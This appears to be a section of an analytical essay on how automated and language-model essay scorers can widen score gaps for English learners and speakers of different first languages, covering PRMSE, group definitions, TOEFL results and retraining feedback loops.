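Casabianca and colleagues explore a newer measure, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE). It measures how well the machine predicts a response's "true" human score, the average that an unlimited number of raters would give it. PRMSE is 1 minus the ratio of the machine's average squared error to the variance of the true scores. This removes the random errors of individual raters and can give a very different result. On one question, PRMSE was only 0.25, although kappa was 0.86 and the average scores were almost identical. But PRMSE has no generally accepted cut-off, and averaging over raters doesn't remove a bias that they all share.

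Laws that require representative training data may not solve this problem. A bill in the Texas Legislature (2025) would allow certain automated scoring only if its training samples were representative and included emergent bilingual students, and if an independent body had evaluated it. The independent evaluation could be valuable, but top-scoring English learners are as rare in a representative sample as in the population, so the California training data would probably meet the sampling requirement.

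To protect top-scoring English learners, a tolerance has to apply to them specifically, for example by limiting the difference in miss rates between English learners and other students among those with the top human score. Checking that limit requires enough top-scoring English learners in the test set, which may be one reason why organisations prefer averages.

### Seven categories become two

Both exam studies merge the state's seven categories of English proficiency into two groups, and Guo and colleagues count reclassified former English learners among the other students.

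Grouping former English learners with "other students" skews the comparison if they still write somewhat like current English learners. Suppose the model in the worked example also took high scores away from 20 former English learners. The predicted rate for "other students" would fall from 0.305 to about 0.302, and BiasAmp would fall from 0.017 to 0.014. The measure would improve even though the model had harmed more students with a background in another language.

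Splitting students into current English learners, former English learners and everyone else would prevent this, and the state already publishes results for reclassified students. The rare subgroup would stay the same size, because current English learners would still form one group.

Merging English learners into a single group of "non-native speakers" also hides differences between speakers of different first languages. Gayed used a language model to score TOEFL essays that human raters had placed in a low, medium or high band. The model moved 52% of the low-band essays by speakers of European languages into a higher band, compared with 34% of those by speakers of East Asian languages. Of the essays that human raters had placed in the high band, the model also placed 85.6% of those by German speakers there, but only 51.6% of those by Japanese speakers.

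Part of the difference may be real, since the bands are wide and European-language writers may cluster near the top of each. Gayed could not separate this from bias, because the public data contain only the bands.

### Other kinds of scorer

Most of the evidence on bias amplification comes from image networks, simple linear models and BERT models trained on human scores. Group differences also appear in older scoring software. *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) examines notable differences between machine and human scores for some demographic groups on the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. The National Academies report *A Pragmatic Future for NAEP* (2022) mentions some evidence that machine and human scores match less well for English learners. Neither finding shows whether the machine widened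 a gap.

Gayed's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a large language model widened the gap between groups. German speakers had the largest share of high-band essays, 61.2%, and Japanese speakers the smallest, 17.1%, a gap of 44 points. The model's accuracy in each band implies that it put between 9% and 14% of the Japanese speakers' essays in the high band. For German speakers, the share was 65% or 66% if the model moved up at least nine in ten of the medium-band essays it misplaced, which is likely given how generously it scored this group. In that case the gap widened by 7 to 13 points, several times the widening in the exam study, although this compares the two most different of 11 groups.

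An earlier study by Liu, Qi and Lu (2025), which Gayed summarises, had similar results. They adapted GPT-3.5 to score essays by speakers of four languages, and it gave all four groups higher scores than human raters did, especially German speakers.

Gayed's model was trained on human-scored essays, though on different topics from the ones it scored. Evidence on models that receive only instructions is scarcer. A summary in Measurement Inc.'s *Research & Expertise* compares GPT-4o, working from prompts, with an adapted model and an older engine based on measured text features. Careful prompts brought GPT-4o close to human performance, but the adapted model agreed most closely with human raters. All the models showed some differences between groups. Feser and Tschisgale also gave two language models only the scoring rules, in their case for physics explanations, and the models tended to underrate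 students with weaker language.

These results are too few, and the models too old, to show how today's language models would score English learners. They do suggest that removing the local training data doesn't remove the problem.

They also change what the measure means, because without training labels there is no gap in the training data for the model to amplify. The formula still works, but it gives only the difference between the model's gap and the gap in whichever human scores the analyst chose, much as with the pronouns. In that case, rarity in the local data can't explain a wider gap, but rarity in the text the model learned from could.

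### Does a wider gap feed on itself?

Wang and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which low scores lead to discouragement and then to fewer strong answers. Their experiments don't test this loop because the researchers train each model only once.

The best-known theory of such a loop is by Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. They consider a service that repeatedly retrains its model on its current users, some of whom leave if the model works badly for them:

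next number of users in a group = current number × share who stay + newcomers.

The share of a group's users who stay falls as the group's average loss rises. With 50 newcomers per round, a group in which 90% stay settles at 50/0.1 = 500 users. If the model gets worse for them and only 80% stay, the group shrinks to 250. It then has less weight in the overall average loss, so the next model may perform even worse for it. Hashimoto and colleagues show that minimising the average loss can make an initially fair model unfair in this way.

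The loop is weaker for an exam than for such a service. Students who dislike their scores can't easily leave a state test, so the number of answers from English learners does not fall. Each student also takes the Grade 8 test only once, so next year's training answers come from different children. Discouragement would have to reach them through teachers, schools or older students.

A more direct loop would arise if a company trained its next model on the current model's scores, since each model would reproduce the previous widening and could add to it. The Texas agency avoids this by retraining its models during each test period on a random sample of answers that people have scored without seeing the machine's score. The human raters' bias would still carry over.

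The loop could even make top-scoring answers from English learners less rare. If a harsh scorer on an English-proficiency test kept capable students classified as English learners for longer, the group would contain more strong writers and produce more top-scoring answers on other exams, but the scorer would still have treated those students unfairly.

Texas may have the data for a proper test. People score a random tenth of the answers and their score is final, so whether a student gets a human or a machine score is random. An analyst could compare the later written work of English learners in the two groups. The comparison would need a large sample because most students would have received the same score either way, but the state scored about 9.7 million answers on these tests in spring 2024 alone.
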